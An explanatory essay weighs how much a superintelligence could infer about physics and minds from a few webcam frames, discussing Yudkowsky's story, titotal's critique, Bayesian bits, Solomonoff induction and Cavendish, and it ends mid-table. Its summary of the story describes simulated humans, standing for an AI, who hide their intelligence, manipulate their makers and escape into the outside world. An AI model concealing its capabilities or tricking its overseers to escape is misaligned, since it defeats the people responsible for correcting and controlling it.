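# How much a general intelligence could infer about physics, chemistry and other minds from limited observations

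## The falling-apple claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Scientists have usually needed a great many observations to learn the laws of nature. Centuries of astronomy and laboratory work came between the first careful records of the planets and general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. A superintelligence, a hypothetical reasoner far better than any human at drawing conclusions from evidence, might have reached the same theory from much less data. Writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed since 2008 about how much less.

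The dispute began with *That Alien Message*, a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, published on 22 May 2008. In it he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Readers began to argue within days, some doubting the claim about gravity and others asking whether such a reasoner could also deduce chemistry, the laws of other universes, or the psychology of whoever had made the video.

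### The story

Yudkowsky sets the story on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to grow brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, one star every 1.005 seconds. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, yet their changes all reach Earth at this regular interval. If bright stands for 1 and dim for 0, the sky transmits about one binary digit, or bit, per second.

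The analysts find structure in the data long before they know what it means. Neighbouring blocks of 32 bits differ in only a few places, and the sequence approximately repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests rows of 512 cells with 32 bits per cell. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 256 rows have arrived, for a total of 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256). After years of work, two main theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. To guard against theories that merely fit the known data, people occasionally show the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the rest, then test the students' models on the remaining 224.

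Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. The third grid, after another ten years, carries information about accelerations, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. Four grids total about two megabytes.

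Thousands of years later, the frames show tentacled aliens moving objects and making signs, apparently to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens are not very intelligent and that our universe is a simulation running on the aliens' computer. They work out the aliens' psychology and hide their own intelligence. Eventually they talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick one alien into mixing vials that arrive by post, which lets them build nanomachines in the outside world. The humans represent an AI, and the aliens represent its makers.

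In *That Alien Message*, the humans go from first conversation to escape in three alien days, which are half a billion years for them, or roughly 1,900 years of human thought per alien second. The story is therefore about speed as much as cleverness. As one reader commented, the humans also never work from the grids alone, because they bring thousands of years of science to them. In a partial answer, Yudkowsky argues that mathematicians in a universe with quite different physics would still have invented vector spaces, projections and calculus, since mathematics doesn't depend on observation. But this covers only the mathematics. A civilisation that has handled solid objects for millennia also has a good idea of what physics tends to be like, and a machine that has seen only three frames lacks that experience.

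### What the apple sentence claims

Yudkowsky uses the apple to illustrate his point that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He claims only that the superintelligence "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. It might well rank Newtonian mechanics higher, but Einstein's theory would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed the balance of forces in a bent blade of grass.

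The claim specifies three frames because estimating an acceleration takes three positions. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are measured at equal intervals Δt, the acceleration is (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/Δt². Two frames give only a speed. A milder version of the claim appears in the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a 2012 repost, where a large team of physicists and cryptographers could use one or two frames to infer only "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning the rule that a falling body accelerates constantly. One or two frames are too few to establish even this rule by measurement, because checking that an acceleration stays constant takes four.

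People who argue about the original sentence often have different claims in mind, and at least four are worth keeping apart.

- **Inventing the equations.** A reasoner with enough spare time could write down general relativity with no webcam at all. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein had a use for it. On this reading the claim is easy to grant, and the apple contributes nothing.
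- **Keeping them as a live hypothesis.** Here the theory is on a list of candidates whose predictions the reasoner actually compares with what it sees. Yudkowsky's wording fits this reading best.
- **Believing them.** This would mean a probability above one half, say. Yudkowsky does not claim it, and he lets Newton stay ahead.
- **Being able to act on them.** A reasoner in this position could rely on the theory to build something or to predict something new.

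The computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed attack on the sentence in 2023. titotal read it as claiming that three frames of an apple would put Newton's law of gravitation near the top of the ranking of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a "decently high likelihood". titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing them, and argues that what matters is whether the knowledge "could be used to achieve things". The sentence doesn't claim that much, but the strong reading seems fair to the story, because the humans escape only by doing engineering with the physics they have inferred. Anyone who defends the sentence as claiming only "a live hypothesis" therefore gives up most of what the plot needs.

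### Bits, priors and likelihood ratios

Both sides argue in the language of Bayesian inference, the theory of how evidence should change probabilities. The probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question is its prior. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives the rule that connects them in its handiest form:

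posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why people count evidence in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, two bits quadruple them, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagines a box that always beeps for the winning lottery combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. A beep has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, so it provides two bits of evidence.

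Thirty bits of data are enough to single out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses, because 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824. If the hypotheses are numbered in binary and each bit reveals one digit of the true one's number, each digit rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses, and only one is left after thirty digits.

The example works only because each bit helps distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. If the thirty bits come from separate tests, each of which a false hypothesis passes half the time by luck, on average about one false hypothesis will pass all thirty along with the true one. The odds are then roughly even, and it takes another ten bits to bring them to about a thousand to one. If every hypothesis predicts the same value for a bit, observing that bit doesn't change the odds. Engineers also measure data in bits, but a file can hold millions of bits of data and very few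 bits of evidence on the question at hand.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit on what a reasoner can deduce. He writes that one further bit of data "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half" of the remaining probability. This limit applies to the average. Suppose each surviving hypothesis predicts a definite value for the next bit, and those that predict a 1 have a combined probability of p. A 1 eliminates 1 − p of the probability and a 0 eliminates p, so the average loss is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A single surprising bit can eliminate much more. If p is one in a thousand and the bit is a 1, 99.9% of the probability is eliminated. Arthur Frost, who adapted the story for an animated film in 2024, writes that each bit can "at most halve your uncertainty", which omits the distinction between the average and a single bit.

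Skill makes a difference within the limit. A reasoner who can rule out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs about 72 observations to narrow a billion hypotheses to one, while a reasoner who can rule out half needs 30. But no skill helps when the likelihood ratio is exactly one. Philosophers call it underdetermination when several incompatible hypotheses fit the same evidence, as they do with the apple. Newton's law is the limit of general relativity for weak gravity and low speeds, so the two theories predict the same fall to far more decimal places than a webcam records. The video therefore leaves the prior odds between them unchanged, whether it has three frames or three million.

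In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that singling out the correct theory for consideration takes most of the evidence needed to believe it. He reasons that picking the right answer out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits of evidence, whether one calls the process deduction or a hunch. Einstein must therefore have had at least that much evidence by the time he first wrote down the correct equations, and it would be a strange coincidence if he had exactly enough to notice the theory but too little to trust it. One reader replied that most theorists who feel sure of their theories are wrong, so Einstein may have been one who happened to be right.

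Whatever its merits for Einstein, the argument does not apply to the webcam case, because it concerns a mind that can consider only one theory, or a few, at a time. A machine that can consider a billion theories at once can include general relativity with about thirty bits less evidence than it would need to pick that theory out alone. So when such a machine has the theory "under direct consideration", it is correspondingly further from believing it than a mind that can consider only one theory would be.

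### Solomonoff induction

The apple data cannot distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Nothing so far explains where priors come from. For that, Yudkowsky relies on a proposal that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made in the 1960s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes Solomonoff induction as a combination of Bayesian reasoning and algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length is called the thing's Kolmogorov complexity.

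Informally, Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so a program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the rest. Simplicity and evidence are both measured in bits, so a hypothesis whose program is thirty bits longer than a rival's needs thirty bits of evidence to reach the same weight.

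Yudkowsky uses this scheme to show how far away the theoretical limit is. With infinite computing power, he writes, one could simulate every universe with simple physics and search for those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Each hypothesis must include both physical laws and what people in this debate call bridge rules, which specify how a world with those laws produces the observer's data. Any bit that correlates even slightly with some feature of the world, across all these simulated universes, then carries information about that feature. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that learning from finite data has a bound, they assume the bound is modest, although a bound can be very high, as it is for the power of a supernova.

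Nobody can run Solomonoff induction in full, because some short program may have produced no output yet, and no general method can tell whether it ever will. gjm, commenting on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), noted that the scheme can be restricted to programs of limited length and running time, but that any version large enough to be useful would still be too much for a computer the size of the observable universe. The gap between Einstein and the ideal shows that data can contain far more information than people extract from them, but not how much of it a physical machine could extract. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data with full efficiency.

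### The questions the readers raised

The 2008 comments already contain the main lines of the later debate. On the laws of physics, one reader asked whether thought could replace experiment. Many theories of proton decay, for instance, fit the same results at a given precision, and only a better experiment can tell them apart. Another reader, Pearson, proposed giving a simplified, computable version of Solomonoff induction three frames of a falling ball, or a picture of bent grass, to see whether it produced anything like modern physics. Pearson expected it would not. Yudkowsky answered that building an AI able to pass such a test would be a very risky way to get evidence, since by then people would either have solved the problem of making it safe or be as good as dead.

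The other questions came from an exchange about a video of a falling rock. A reader named Nick doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from it, because many different alien species might have filmed the same thing. Marcello replied with a list of facts about the planet, the camera and its makers that an AI could infer from the footage. Nick accepted most of the list but not chemistry, writing, "Unless there's only one consistent TOE, I doubt it could deduce chemistry". A TOE, or theory of everything, is a single theory from which all fundamental physical laws would follow. If only one were logically possible, a reasoner could in principle find it without any observations.

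Nick's remark combines two separate questions, whether the laws of physics yield chemistry and whether those laws could have been different. Even if only one set of laws were possible, a reasoner that couldn't carry out the calculation couldn't derive chemistry from it. If many sets were possible, a reasoner might still learn from observation which one holds. The second question matters because Nick had meant to include other universes among the places the video might come from. If only one set of laws is possible, a reasoner that knows the laws of its own universe also knows the laws of any other.

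Nick raised the same underdetermination objection about **minds**. Even if the AI knew that oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision had made the video, on a planet of known size, many different psychologies would still fit what it knew, and so would many different ways to manipulate the creatures. The one exception he allowed was that evolution might converge strongly on particular kinds of mind, which he thought had a real chance of being true.

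## The case that a few observations go a long way

People who expect a great deal from a few observations accept that many hypotheses can fit the same evidence. They argue that a good enough reasoner could use data that a human would hardly glance at to rule out far more of those hypotheses than people suppose.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from how wastefully people use data. The narrator of *That Alien Message* points out that physicists have tested whole theories against small differences in particle masses, and that cryptographers have solved deliberately obscured messages shorter than the alien one. Both have happened in reality. Later in the story, a group of physicists uses only the first 32 rows of the second grid, an eighth of the data, to find equations that predict the other 224 rows well. This is fiction and proves nothing, but it shows what success would look like.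 A small part of the data would be enough to find a short law that predicts the rest.

He next argues that the laws of physics are short. He writes that "the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense", meaning that it is not that complicated for someone who already knows the mathematics. Mathematics needs no observations, so a reasoner can work out many mathematical structures before seeing any webcam data, then use the data only to choose among them.

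Finally, Yudkowsky argues that a limit on inference need not be a low one. He grants that a bit removes at most half of the remaining probability on average, that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version would, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it doesn't correlate with in any world the reasoner considers probable. The last two restrictions matter for video, where each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. One commenter objected that a single bit is enough to generate every hypothesis about how the universe works, but leaves the reasoner with an "infinite and very flat search space". The commenter argued that more data would narrow the search, but by less than Yudkowsky implies if the pieces of information mostly depend on each other. Another reader replied that the story allows for such dependence, since the humans learn almost nothing new from the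 fourth grid onwards. That is a fair reading of the story, but it means that nearly everything the humans infer must come from the first few frames and their prior.

The argument depends most on the claim about short laws. Human wastefulness and a high theoretical limit allow for a better reasoner, but they give no reason to think that three frames would be enough for one. Short laws do give a reason to think so, provided that the frames favour the right structure over similar ones.

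In 2009 a defender of the claim cited a simple program that could find conservation laws in measurements of moving objects much faster than a person could. The defender argued that this should raise people's estimate of what a superintelligence could infer from an apple. A critic answered that the program's makers had supplied 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis by choosing the apparatus, the variables and the kind of law to look for. Yudkowsky agreed with the critic. He still held his view about superintelligence, but he thought the experiment was mostly a rigged demonstration and did not support his view.

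### From a grid of numbers to a scene

The most detailed account of how a reasoner that knows no physics might begin came from a forum commenter in 2022. Suppose an alien of roughly human intelligence, with a computer and unlimited patience, receives an uncompressed picture as a string of 1,572,864 bytes. The alien notices that the values nearly repeat every three bytes, and again every 1,024 groups of three. This suggests a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three numbers in each (1,024 × 512 × 3 = 1,572,864). Neighbouring cells have similar values, so the alien looks for a short program that would produce such a grid.

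One candidate is a ray tracer, a program that draws a line from a point through each cell of a grid and finds which object in an imaginary three-dimensional space the line hits. Writing one takes geometry and linear algebra but no physics, and the commenter pointed to a working example in 35 lines of code. Two spheres and two planes give a rough picture of a red apple above a green lawn, with a blue sky and a sun. Describing the apple's shading this way takes fewer bits than describing it as a complicated pattern painted on a flat red disc. The alien then adjusts the shapes until the fit stops improving. Any pattern left in the errors is a clue to something the model lacks, such as lens distortion.

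Critics replied that the commenter was relying mostly on prior knowledge of pictures. One gave the counterexample of a megabyte of readings from a real machine. A compression program can discover that a four-byte value recurs every twenty bytes and changes slowly, and can use that pattern to shrink the file. But nobody could tell from the pattern whether the value is a temperature or a distance, or even whether it is a whole number. The same critic noted that most video files store compressed differences between frames, which look nothing like a grid of colours. The defender conceded that the best lossless image compressors do not work by reconstructing a scene, although the argument implies that they should when computing power is plentiful.

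The counterexample weakens the case for inference from pictures less than the case for inference from data in general. Perspective, shading and overlapping objects leave regularities in a picture that a three-dimensional model explains compactly, whereas a single temperature reading contains no such regularities. The inference from a picture to a scene in space is therefore one of the better-supported parts of the case. It doesn't extend to physics, however, because a ray tracer can render the scene without modeling masses, forces or atoms.

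Another reader suggested that light could solve the problem. On this view, the fall is the least informative part of the video, and the soft shadows and the glow beneath the apple's skin would lead a reasoner to the laws of electromagnetism and from there to relativity. But programmers reproduce these effects with rays and a few rules about surfaces, without a theory of what light is. The 2022 defender was more cautious and left open whether a reasoner that had worked out optics would reach the full laws of physics or settle on something closer to Newton's.

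### What a falling rock would reveal

In reply to Nick's doubts, the commenter Marcello argued that an AI could learn something about seven things from a video of a falling rock: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the chemical composition of the planet, the structure of the camera, the composition of the light source, the colours the camera's makers see, and the fact that they see at all instead of using sonar. Marcello had come up with the list in five minutes, using "a mere human brain".

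Gravity is hard to measure from the video because the video gives acceleration only in pixels per frame squared. Converting this to physical units requires the size of something in the picture and the time between frames. A pebble falling close to the lens under weak gravity can leave the same track as a boulder falling far away under strong gravity.

For the **air**, Marcello proposed using small departures from the rule that the distance fallen grows with the square of time. A later commenter doubted that a video would have the resolution to show them, and a rough calculation supports the doubt. When a rock of ordinary density, ten centimetres across, has fallen one metre, air resistance is about 0.3% of its weight and has held it back by about half a millimetre. That is half a pixel in a frame 1,000 pixels tall that just covers the drop. The lag also depends on the rock's shape and density,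 so even a perfect measurement of the lag would not be enough to determine the density of the air. Another commenter, who had once calculated air resistance from the falling times of coffee filters, pointed out that the effect would be easier to measure with a lighter object.

The **light source** would be hard to identify from a colour image. Chemists identify a glowing substance by its spectrum, the brightness of its light at each wavelength, but a colour camera records only three numbers per pixel. Each is a weighted sum over many wavelengths, and very different spectra can give the same three sums. This is why a screen that emits only red, green and blue light can show a convincing yellow. The reply was that a lens flare might act as a crude spectrometer, since glass bends different wavelengths by different amounts and so spreads them across neighbouring pixels. But if a flare spread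 the visible range of about 300 nanometres over thirty pixels, each pixel would cover ten nanometres, while most of the dark lines astronomers use to recognise elements in sunlight are far less than one nanometre wide. A reasoner might tell the smooth glow of a hot body from the separate bright bands of a fluorescent lamp, but it would learn little about what either was made of.

The rock's composition is no easier to infer. Geologists can often name a mineral on sight because they have handled samples of known composition. A reasoner without that experience would have to calculate how each candidate mineral looks from fundamental laws and constants that it does not yet know. The commenter who raised this objection doubted that any computer could do this calculation.

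The items about the camera and its makers hold up best, because they depend more on the form of the data than on physical constants. Three numbers per cell suggest a device that records three kinds of light and, if it was built for its makers' eyes, makers with three kinds of colour receptor. Even these inferences can be hasty. When the humans in the story find four 8-bit groups in each cell, they at once take the message for a picture made by creatures with four-colour vision. They soon find that these "colours" also affect how neighbouring cells relate to each other, so the numbers cannot simply describe the surfaces of objects.

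A commenter called Caledonian objected more broadly that Marcello's AI already knew about planets, gravitational fields, minerals, optics and human eyes. Marcello conceded that some of the items assumed an AI that knew which universe it was in and only had to work out which planet. But Marcello argued that with a long enough film the AI would not need even that knowledge, because in principle it could try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained what it saw. Marcello accepted that nobody has the computing power for such a search, though intelligent beings do find shortcuts through some searches that look impossible. So the list is fairly persuasive for a reasoner that already knows our physics, but any other reasoner would have to work out the physics first.

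### An undergraduate's chain of derivations

A later commenter on *That Alien Message*, a self-described undergraduate, sketched how a reasoner might find it, starting from kinematics, the description of motion, and ending in quantum mechanics. The table gives a grade for each main link in the sketch. "Deduced" means the result follows mathematically from what came before. "Guessed" means the reasoner must choose among several open alternatives. "Borrowed" means the link relies on something people learned from experiments outside the video.

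| Link | Grade |
|---|---|
| Conservation of energy | Deduced for a body in free fall; guessed as a general law |
| Ideal gas law | Deduced, once the reasoner has borrowed the idea that gases consist of particles |
| Failure of the classical theory of heat radiation | Deduced from a wave theory of light, which the chain has not yet supplied |
| Size of air molecules from the blue sky | Deduced, but only as an upper limit |
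| Coulomb's law for electric charges | Guessed |
| Lorentz invariance | Guessed symmetries, then a deduction that leaves two options |
| Electromagnetism | Deduced, with a borrowed assumption about charge |
| Quantisation | Guessed, with a borrowed picture of the atom |
| Which atomic nuclei are stable | Mostly borrowed |

The first link is sound for the fall itself. A rock falling from rest with acceleration g through a distance h reaches a speed v given by v² = 2gh, so ½v² + gy, where y is its height, stays constant throughout the fall. But when the rock hits the ground, it stops moving. The claim that its energy has turned into heat is a further hypothesis, which physicists accepted in the nineteenth century only after careful measurements.

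The commenter derives the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature, by assuming as little as possible about how a fixed amount of energy is shared among many particles. The same statistics give every possible vibration of a system an equal average energy. Light waves in a hot box can vibrate at ever shorter wavelengths without limit, so this rule predicts an infinite amount of energy, a result physicists call the ultraviolet catastrophe. This is the most impressive step in the argument, because a reasoner needs only to notice that warm objects do not give off infinite light to know that classical physics is wrong somewhere.

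The blue sky proves less than the commenter suggests. Particles much smaller than the wavelength of light scatter it in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the wavelength, so they scatter blue light at 450 nanometres about six times as strongly as red light at 700. A blue sky therefore shows that the air contains particles much smaller than the wavelength of light. But all particles that small produce the same colour, so the colour alone doesn't determine their size.

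For electromagnetism, the commenter starts with Coulomb's law, which states that the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance, and would guess it from geometry or by analogy with gravity. But watching a rock fall wouldn't reveal that gravity follows an inverse-square law, since the pull changes by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop at the Earth's surface. The next step is stronger. If the laws of physics are the same in every direction and for all observers in steady motion, then mathematically either speeds add, as Galileo assumed, or there is a top speed that is the same for everyone, which is Lorentz invariance, the basis of Einstein's special relativity.

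Combining Coulomb's law with Lorentz invariance gives magnetism only with the extra assumption that a particle's electric charge stays the same however fast it moves. People know this about charge from experiments. Newton's gravity is also an inverse-square force, but a particle's energy, which is a source of gravity, changes with its speed, so the effort to reconcile Newton's gravity with Lorentz invariance led to general relativity instead.

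For quantum mechanics, the commenter starts with a problem: an orbiting charge gives off light and loses energy, so a classical atom would collapse in about a hundred-billionth of a second. A reasoner might then allow only certain orbits, as Niels Bohr did, "though maybe not". It might also guess the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, directly. To do so, it would have to relate energy to frequency in time and momentum to frequency in space, which the commenter calls the two hardest guesses. The collapse is a puzzle only for someone who already thinks that atoms contain orbiting charges, and physicists learned that in the laboratory. The commenter then turns to nuclei and a hint about the particle that carries gravity, but admits not knowing how the reasoner would estimate the radius of a nucleus. The commenter also says that the hardest things to find would be the values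 of the fundamental constants and the composition of the objects in view. Water droplets or ripples of hot air in the picture might narrow these down, if the reasoner could calculate such effects from first principles.

Guessing can work for a reasoner that can consider many theories at once, because it can try every alternative. Six guesses with ten options each make a million combinations, and twenty bits of evidence can single out one of them. But those bits have to come from the video, so the alternatives must differ in ways that change the pixels. The right option must also be on each list of ten, and the undergraduate could be sure of that only because physicists had already found it.

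### Feynman's sentence and the ancient atomists

In the first chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* (1963), the physicist Richard Feynman asked what single sentence people should pass on if a catastrophe destroyed all other scientific knowledge. He chose the statement that all things are made of atoms, little particles that move perpetually, attract each other when a little way apart and repel each other when squeezed together. He said that anyone who applied some imagination and thought could find in it "an enormous amount of information about the world". He then used it to explain why gases exert pressure, why evaporation cools a liquid and how salt dissolves.

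Feynman's thought experiment supports Yudkowsky's view that short laws have many consequences. It is not evidence about how much data a reasoner needs to find the laws, because the survivors receive the sentence from people who have already done the experiments.

Leucippus and Democritus taught in the fifth century BC that everything consists of atoms moving in empty space, and Epicurus and the Roman poet Lucretius later developed the idea. Their work is a partial test of how much people can infer from that one statement. The atomists drew some good conclusions. Lucretius explained that wet clothes dry because the water leaves in particles too small to see, and that a ring wears thin on the finger in the same way. Epicurus held that heavy and light atoms move equally fast through empty space. But Lucretius also concluded that bitter things taste bitter because their atoms are hooked, and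 none of the ancient atomists arrived at a gas law or a reliable figure for the size of an atom.

The ancient atomists had only part of Feynman's sentence, because their atoms collided and hooked together but did not attract each other at a distance. The undergraduate commenter thought that atomism "on the level of Democritus" would be enough to write down the van der Waals equation. But that equation corrects the ideal gas law for the attraction between molecules as well as their size, and Democritus's atomism could have supplied only the size.

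The atomists also lacked the mathematics, and a defender of Yudkowsky can fairly attribute much of their failure to that. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used moving particles to derive the rule that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. But Robert Boyle had already published measurements showing this, so Bernoulli knew what answer he had to reach. Epicurus had no such measurements to guide him, and he advised his followers to accept every explanation of eclipses and other events in the sky that agreed with what they saw.

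## The case that observations must be fit for the purpose

Epicurus's advice about eclipses also applies to the falling apple, because several explanations of the fall agree with everything in the video. titotal's 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* uses this point to argue at length against the webcam claim. titotal assumes that the superintelligence has all the mathematics it could need and has somehow decoded the picture files. But titotal objects that a webcam pointed at an apple is the wrong instrument for learning about gravity, and that intelligence cannot make up for that.

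### What a few frames can show

titotal accepts that the first few images are worth a great deal. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two frames. Inside the red patch, markings near the middle shift further than markings near the edges, some markings vanish at one edge, and new ones appear at the opposite edge. Nothing of the kind happens outside the patch. A solid object turning in three-dimensional space would produce this pattern on a flat image, so a good reasoner could guess from two frames that there are objects and that they have depth. A third frame can show the apple changing speed, which makes theories of acceleration worth considering.

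After that, extra frames quickly become less informative. A few more make constant acceleration more probable, but by frame 21 the remaining hypotheses all predict nearly the same picture, so seeing it hardly changes their relative odds. titotal compares this to a pitch-black room, where a 400-megapixel camera records nothing more useful than a toy camera would. Extra frames also average out measurement errors, but slowly. If the errors are independent, a hundred times as many frames over the same fall make the estimated acceleration only ten times as precise.

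titotal argues that Yudkowsky's bent blade of grass is no better as evidence. A reasoner could model the blade as a thin sheet, simulate many starting shapes, and notice that a downward force produces realistic ones. But it would not know the blade's density or what keeps it upright, which depends partly on structures inside the plant's cells that a webcam cannot record. How far a blade bends depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so heavy grass under weak gravity can bend exactly as light grass does under strong gravity.

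### Two apples side by side

Under Newton's law of gravitation, every mass attracts every other. A video of two falling apples shows them speeding up at the same rate in the same direction, but not moving towards each other. titotal argues that for a reasoner who has never heard of the Earth, this observation counts against the law.

The attraction is there, but it is minute. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives:

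force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². Starting from rest, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, roughly a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. Alone in empty space, the two would meet after a little over a day. titotal's post gives one atom's width and five days because it treats the force in newtons as the acceleration, which would be right only for one-kilogram apples. The correct effect is ten times larger but still far too small to observe. Apples take less than half a second to fall one metre, and in that time each moves towards the other by about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

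A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. If each video fixes an apple's position to within a millimetre, a reasoner trying to average out the wind would need more than 10¹⁷ videos to bring the average error down to the size of the effect. titotal doubts that even this would work, since wind is not perfectly random. Two apples close together change the flow of air between them, which might nudge them together slightly every time, and averaging cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction.

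But the evidence against attraction is weaker than it first looks, because a reasoner that treats the strength of the attraction as unknown can rule out only strengths large enough to see. Gravity would have to be nearly 400 million times as strong as it is for each apple to shift sideways by a millimetre during a one-metre fall. All weaker attractions remain possible, including the true one. It also remains possible that apples do not attract each other at all, and titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours that theory when no attraction is visible.

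### Rival explanations of the fall

The webcam records that things accelerate downwards, but not why. titotal lists several possible reasons that don't involve masses attracting each other. The camera might be aboard a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate. The ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might carry an unseen property, similar to electric charge, that determines how strongly the ground attracts them. Or objects might naturally accelerate until something stops them.

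A person who could act on the scene could test some of these. Dropping objects of many different materials might reveal a hidden charge, if one of them fell differently. Carrying the apparatus up a mountain would show whether the pull weakens with height. The webcam could do neither, and a reader of the post pointed out that it couldn't show how heavy the apple is, since the object might be something like a helium balloon.

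The spaceship is harder to rule out, because inside a small closed room a steady acceleration has the same effects as uniform gravity. Einstein started from this equivalence in 1907 and built general relativity on it. A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly say that a reasoner who thinks of the spaceship has already had one of the main ideas behind the theory. That supports the claim that a superintelligence would invent general relativity as a hypothesis, but thinking of the spaceship gives the reasoner no evidence that there is a large mass nearby or that mass curves spacetime.

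To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner has to suppose that there is a body out of view, some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, whose centre is millions of times further away than anything in the picture. titotal thinks Ockham's razor counts heavily against such a body. One reader answered that any intelligent observer would expect the world to continue beyond the frame, and that planets are not a strange idea to someone who has already thought of attraction. The reader has a point, because even a very large object can be described very briefly.

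titotal is on firmer ground about the form of the law. Even if masses attract, the force might fall with the cube of the distance, or with its logarithm, or not change with distance at all. Readers replied that an inverse-square law is the natural choice in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. This is a good reason to put the inverse-square law on the list. But three frames contain no sign that the force varies with distance in the first place.

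### Cavendish's shut room

titotal contrasts the webcam with the apparatus that Henry Cavendish, an English natural philosopher, used in the 1790s to measure the attraction between lead balls. Cavendish wanted to know the density of the Earth. The Royal Society had set up a "Committee of Attraction" for this purpose in 1772, and its members, Cavendish among them, measured how far a large Scottish mountain pulled a plumb line to one side. According to the American Physical Society's *June 1798* (2008), they concluded that the Earth is about 4.5 times as dense as water, but Cavendish thought some of their assumptions unfounded. In 1797 he began his own experiments with a balance that the clergyman John Michell had designed.

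*Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (Cavendish, 1798) describes a horizontal six-foot wooden arm hung from a slender wire about 40 inches long, with a two-inch lead ball hanging from each end of the arm. Two large lead weights stood close to the balls, placed so that both pulled the arm round in the same direction. Michell had planned to use weights eight inches across, each of which would attract the nearby ball with a force of no more than one fifty-millionth of the ball's weight. titotal mistakes this ratio for an angle and writes that the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree. In the first trials, the ends of the arm moved about three quarters of an inch, so the arm turned by more than one degree.

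A webcam could have recorded a movement of that size, and an observer with good eyesight could have seen it. An ordinary scene lacks the thin wire, which carries the weight of the balls but resists twisting so weakly that even a minute force turns the arm a long way.

Cavendish put much of his work into keeping other forces out. He found that slight differences in temperature were the worst problem, because air rises on the warmer side of the case and sinks on the cooler side, and the current pushes the arm. So he kept the room shut, watched the arm from outside through telescopes, and moved the weights with a cord that passed through the wall. Michell had planned to note where the arm came to rest, move the weights to the opposite sides of the balls, and note the position again. Half the difference gives the pull of the weights. A steady disturbance, such as a slight twist in the wire, affects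 both readings equally and cancels out.

Cavendish also tested the apparatus. Iron rods held up the weights at first, and he wondered whether magnetism might add to the weights' pull on the arm. He took the weights off, moved the rods alone, and saw the arm shift by more than the rods' gravity could explain. When he replaced the iron with copper, the arm still moved a little, though less regularly. He attributed this to some accidental cause and went on. His final figure for the Earth's density was 5.48 times that of water, within one per cent of the modern value.

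### Watching and intervening

Cavendish intervened when he moved the weights and changed the rods. He changed one thing and watched the result, whereas a passive observer sees only what happens anyway. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three layers: what an observer sees, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved that complete answers at one layer almost never settle every question at the next, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem.

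One of their examples has only two variables, whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient recovers. Two fair coins that nobody sees stand for everything else about the patient. In one possible world, the first coin decides who gets the treatment and the second decides who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In another world, patients get the treatment only when their two coins match, and they recover as follows:

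| First coin | Second coin | Treated, if left alone? | Recovers, if left alone? | Recovers, if doctors treat everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
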